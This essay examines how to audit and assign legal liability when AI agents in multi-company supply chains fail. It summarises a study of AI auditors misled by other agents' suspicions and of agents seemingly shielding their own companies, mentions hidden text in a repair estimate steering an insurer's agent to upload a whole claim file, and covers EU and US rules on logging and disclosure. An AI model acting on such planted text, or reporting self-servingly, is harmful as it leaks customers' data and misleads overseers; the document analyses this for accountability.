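The insurer's auditor is likely to receive reports that already contain each supplier's conclusion. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested how much this affects an AI auditor. Six agents represented the stages of a supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, and one, three or six companies controlled them. Arslan introduced a defect at one of the first five stages. Each agent reported its observations and, if it had noticed a problem, named the stage it suspected. Another model, acting as the auditor, then had to find where the defect began.

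In 95% of cases, the auditor using the reports chose a stage that at least one agent had suspected. This worked well when one of the agents was right. When GPT-4.1 mini ran the chain, however, no agent had suspected the correct stage in 59.5% of cases. The auditor found the correct stage in only 4.1% of those cases, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among the five stages. When given the original documents for the same cases, it found the correct stage 60.3% of the time.

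Arslan then deleted only the words stating the suspected stage.

| Model running the chain | Agents' suspicion | Auditor's accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Since everything else in the reports stayed the same, the deleted words must have caused much of the error. Removing them lowers accuracy when the agents are right, but on these figures it improves accuracy overall if the agents are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Accuracy also rose by 8.5 to 39.0 percentage points when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 audited reports without the wrong suspicions. In a simulated software company's supply chain, the gains were larger and there was no clear loss of accuracy when the agents were right.

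The auditor was also poor at rejecting false alarms. When there was no defect and no agent raised an alarm, it accused nobody in 7,996 cases. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini running the chain and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Arslan set out to test whether agents raise fewer alarms when they share responsibility, and found no evidence that this worsens in chains with more companies. The test of the deleted words was a follow-up, so it is less conclusive than a planned experiment, though replications with newer auditors and a second supply chain strengthen it. The supply chains were simulated, and the results don't show how human auditors would behave. Still, the insurer could easily have its auditor, human or AI, examine the suppliers' records before reading their conclusions.

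At first, the agents also seemed to protect their own companies. With six companies and GPT-4.1 mini, an agent identified the source of a defect in 37.2% of cases when another company had caused it, but in 6.1% when its own company had. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

This apparent bias disappeared when Arslan accounted for each agent's position. In a chain of six companies, each company has one agent. When the defect begins at that agent's own stage, it appears in the material the agent receives, so the agent naturally suspects an earlier stage. Arslan checked this in chains where one company ran all six stages, so no agent could blame a rival. For agents one stage after the defect, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where in the chain the defect was. Accuracy at the same positions in three-company chains was nearly identical, for example 97.6%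 compared with 97.7%.

The agents had no money at stake, but the insurer's suppliers do, so their reports may well be self-serving. A supplier can also blame another company because it saw only part of what happened. The hosting company's logs might show a permitted upload and nothing unusual in the sandbox. If the hosting company never saw the hidden text in the estimate, it could honestly conclude that the skill was at fault.

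## Does finding the cause settle who is responsible?

Suppose the auditor's reruns show that the agent sent the whole claim file because the repair skill asked for "the claim documents", and that the failure disappears when the skill asks for the photographs and the estimate instead. The technical cause is then a phrase that the software firm wrote. It doesn't follow that the firm broke a duty or has to compensate the customer.

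### Cause, breach and liability

Suppose the auditor also finds that the hosting company loaded version 6 of the sandbox profile, although its contract required version 7. The hosting company broke its contract, but this did not cause the harm, because version 7 would have allowed the upload too. The software firm may have caused the harm and still not have broken any duty, because it promised nothing about medical reports and the insurer approved its text. The customer has no contract with either company, so she would probably claim against the insurer, which collected her data and chose to give the work to an agent.

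Cause, breach and liability thus fall on three different parties, and each needs its own evidence. Reruns can establish the cause. To establish a breach, the auditor needs the text of the duty and a record of what the company did, so attestation helps most here. For example, a signed measurement of version 6 and a contract that specifies version 7 together provide almost all the proof needed. Liability depends on the law and on the kind of damage.

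Sometimes an agent fails without anyone having broken a rule. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent told to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes both groups, but the user meant only that person's emails from the last month. The agent had permission to delete the emails, and no attacker was involved. Anthropic argues that NIST's guidance has no category for such a failure because it assumes an outside attacker or someone who deliberately misuses the system. The insurer's upload could be the same kind of failure.

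### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to an investigation like the insurer's, but they apply only to high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, high-risk systems include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and systems built into regulated products. An agent that sends car photographs to a repair firm probably isn't high-risk, but the same agent probably would be if the insurer used it to rank job applicants.

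The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a regulation that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

**Article 12**, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale, and let the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it doesn't specify who must write the log or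 require signatures, hashes or a second record that the harness can't alter.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI systems share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to check the work. This is one reading of Article 12, not a ruling, but it fits the insurer's case, since even a perfect log of the upload wouldn't show whether anyone there was responsible for reviewing it.

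**Article 25** covers the supply chain. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns another system to a high-risk use becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. However, the original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might therefore leave the insurer without this help.

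The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model, and this exemption could cover many skills. An auditor would want the agreement to have a broader purpose, since it only has to help the provider comply and need not help an outsider find out what went wrong.

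Real supply chains may not fit these roles. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes them as often far more complex and changeable than the Act's categories. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) separates model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and divides duties among them using principles that include control and foreseeability. The insurer would be both integrator and deployer, because it assembles its agent from other companies' parts and then uses it.

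Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines a serious incident as a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a high-risk system leaked a medical report, a regulator might count that as a breach of fundamental rights.

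The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and under the European Commission's *Article 73* it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

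This last rule would protect the evidence for reruns, but only against the provider's own investigation. It would not cover a routine update by the AI company, which could also remove the old model. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the other two, and the Commission's text gives no start date for it. Since it concerns only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

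### Winning a claim without finding the cause

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies sooner, to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must pass the necessary laws by the same date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. A software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, so an agent already in use could come under the new rules later.

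The Directive makes manufacturers liable without fault. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers.

It would probably not help the insurer's customer, though. The Directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It leaves data leaks to data-protection law. Suppose instead that the agent deleted the customer's private photographs from her online folder, and she had to pay a specialist to recover them. She sues the insurer as the agent's manufacturer, because the definition includes a company that develops a product for its own use.

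If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the insurer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. This can include documents that the insurer has to compile. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the insurer to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so thirty thousand lines of log might not be enough.

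She may also benefit from several presumptions, each of which the insurer can rebut.

| What happens in court | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
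| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

For the last presumption, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult.

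A court can therefore hold a company liable even if no investigator has found the cause. Where a decisive record is missing, Zhao's method would return "undecidable", but a judge might presume a defect. The Directive's preamble specifically mentions products that lack the logging capability the law requires, so once Article 12 applies, a court could presume that a high-risk system without proper logs is defective.

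The insurer has to disclose the evidence it has, but the record of the loaded sandbox profile may exist only at the hosting company, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The customer could also sue the hosting company, if a court accepts that that company manufactured the product or a defective component.

When there are several defendants, finding the cause settles even less about who pays. If the skill and the platform were both defective, the customer could claim the full amount from either manufacturer, and the one that paid could then try to recover a share from the other. But if the software firm was a small enterprise when it released the skill, the insurer may have agreed by contract not to seek that share. The insurer would then pay for a fault that the investigation had traced to the skill.

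If the author gave the skill away outside any business, the Directive doesn't apply to the author, although it can apply to a company that builds the skill into a commercial product. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person because a third party contributed to the harm, for instance by exploiting a security flaw. Hiding text in a repair estimate might count as such an act. It is less clear whether a skill written in ordinary prose is a product, because the Directive covers software but not information.

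These provisions of the AI Act and the Directive require logs, cooperation, reports and disclosure, but not cryptographic attestation. A court can accept an unsigned log if it believes it. A supplier may still want signed evidence to defend itself. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product, and the software firm could use its signature on version 2.3 to show that somebody changed the skill afterwards. The defence fails if the defect came from an update under the firm's control.

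### Audits in the United States

Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both concern AI audits. At the federal level, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

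An audit of a company's controls may not produce the evidence needed to settle a dispute. An auditor could find in March that a developer has sound procedures for its sandboxes and still be unable to determine which profile one server loaded one afternoon in October. An audit would help more if the auditor checked that the company keeps such records, by choosing some past runs and asking for the exact configuration of each. The accord also includes only developers and a chip maker, so the insurer's hosting company and whoever wrote its skill are probably outside it.

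### Can a customer see the layer it is responsible for?

Where the law leaves room, suppliers publish their own divisions of responsibility. The industry group CoSAI proposes a general division in its *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which argues that blurred boundaries make responsible parties hard to identify and delay the resolution of incidents. According to Northwoods Sentinel's *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), a personal essay, the framework has five layers and allows exactly one accountable party for each activity. This rule is convenient for assigning work in advance, but after an incident with two causes it could lead an investigator to blame only one party.

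Anthropic's account uses the four layers from the first section. A well-trained model can still do harm through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment, so Anthropic concludes that security depends on choices by everyone involved. It urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent.

Anthropic's page doesn't assign an owner to each layer, though Backslash Security, a vendor, reads it as making the model provider the owner of the model layer only. Anthropic also supplies harnesses and hosts environments for some of its own products, so a customer who accepted that reading might take the blame for a sandbox that Anthropic ran.

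Anthropic explicitly divides responsibility for one arrangement, in which its service directs the agent but the customer runs the sandbox. According to its *Security model*, Anthropic secures the sessions, the work queue and the separation between customers. The customer is responsible for the sandbox image, limits on outgoing traffic, key storage and log retention. Anthropic doesn't inspect the image and can't detect a compromised component inside it.

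Dividing responsibility by layer in this way is fair to the extent that the customer controls the machine and can put its own monitor on it. The division is hardest to defend when the sandbox runs on the supplier's servers. The customer may then be responsible for the agent's permissions and tools but unable to install a monitor, inspect the sandbox or check which limits applied. It has only the supplier's session log and its own boundary records, such as those of credential use and network traffic.

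The insurer chose the limits in version 7 of the sandbox profile, so a list of responsibilities might name it as the profile's owner, but only its hosting company could see that version 6 was running. A fairer rule would make a party responsible for a layer only if it controls that layer or can get evidence about it. If the insurer can do neither, the contract should give it access to the evidence.

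### Asking later whether a run was affected

An opinion column in SC Media proposes contract terms for this purpose. It is about companies that buy security tests of AI systems and draws on the summer's incidents in test environments. Irregular, which ran several of those environments, later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one problem in a single test scenario. A customer needs to know whether its own tests used the faulty set-up, even if somebody else's test revealed the fault.

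An ordinary incident clause may not help, because it applies when something happens to the customer's own data or systems. The column therefore recommends requiring suppliers to notify customers of a serious defect in any configuration or shared service that the customers' runs used. It also recommends giving customers the right to have the supplier compare their past runs with the faulty configuration and report which ones match.

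The same terms would suit the insurer. Suppose the hosting company discovers in November that some servers loaded version 6 of the profile between 3 and 17 September. The insurer asks which of its claims the agent handled under version 6. The hosting company can answer quickly only if it kept the right records.

| What the insurer asks | Record that the hosting company must have kept |
|---|---|
| Which runs used version 6? | An identifier and time for each run, with the hash of the profile that the server actually loaded |
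| Did the rest of the agent differ too? | The versions of the harness, model and safeguards in each run |
| Could another customer's fault have affected our runs? | Whether the run shared servers or services, and which ones |
| Did anything leave the sandbox? | Network records linked to the run's identifier |
| Can our auditor still examine those runs? | A reference to the stored logs and the date of their deletion |

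A contract clause saying the sandbox is isolated can't replace these records, because the insurer will need them if it wasn't. The profile's label isn't enough either, because a server configured to use version 7 may have enforced version 6.

The column lists the usual obstacles: logs expire, the team running the work never sees the software build identifiers, and someone changes a configuration without recording which jobs picked it up. Most of these are easy to avoid. At 500 bytes per run, the basic record for a million runs would take up 500 MB. The full logs are much larger and could expire sooner, but an auditor could then only identify an affected run, not reconstruct it.

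How long a company keeps records should depend on how late a problem may appear. Anthropic found the first break-ins from its tests about three months after they happened. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, but must normally sue within ten years of the product's release. A hosting company that deletes everything after 90 days could lose the evidence for its own defence.

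The retrospective right relies on the supplier to search its own records and report its own fault, a weakness the column doesn't address. Attestation could reduce this problem. If the insurer received a signed receipt for every run, with a hardware measurement of the loaded profile, it could search for the hash of version 6 itself. The hosting company would only have to announce which hash was faulty.

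The insurer could include these terms in the written agreement that Article 25 requires for high-risk systems, or in an ordinary contract for any other system. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements, and it would be useful for them to include a right to search past runs. The insurer could then list the claims that the agent handled under the wrong limits. Somebody would still have to read those claims to find out whether any other customer's medical report had gone to a repair firm.
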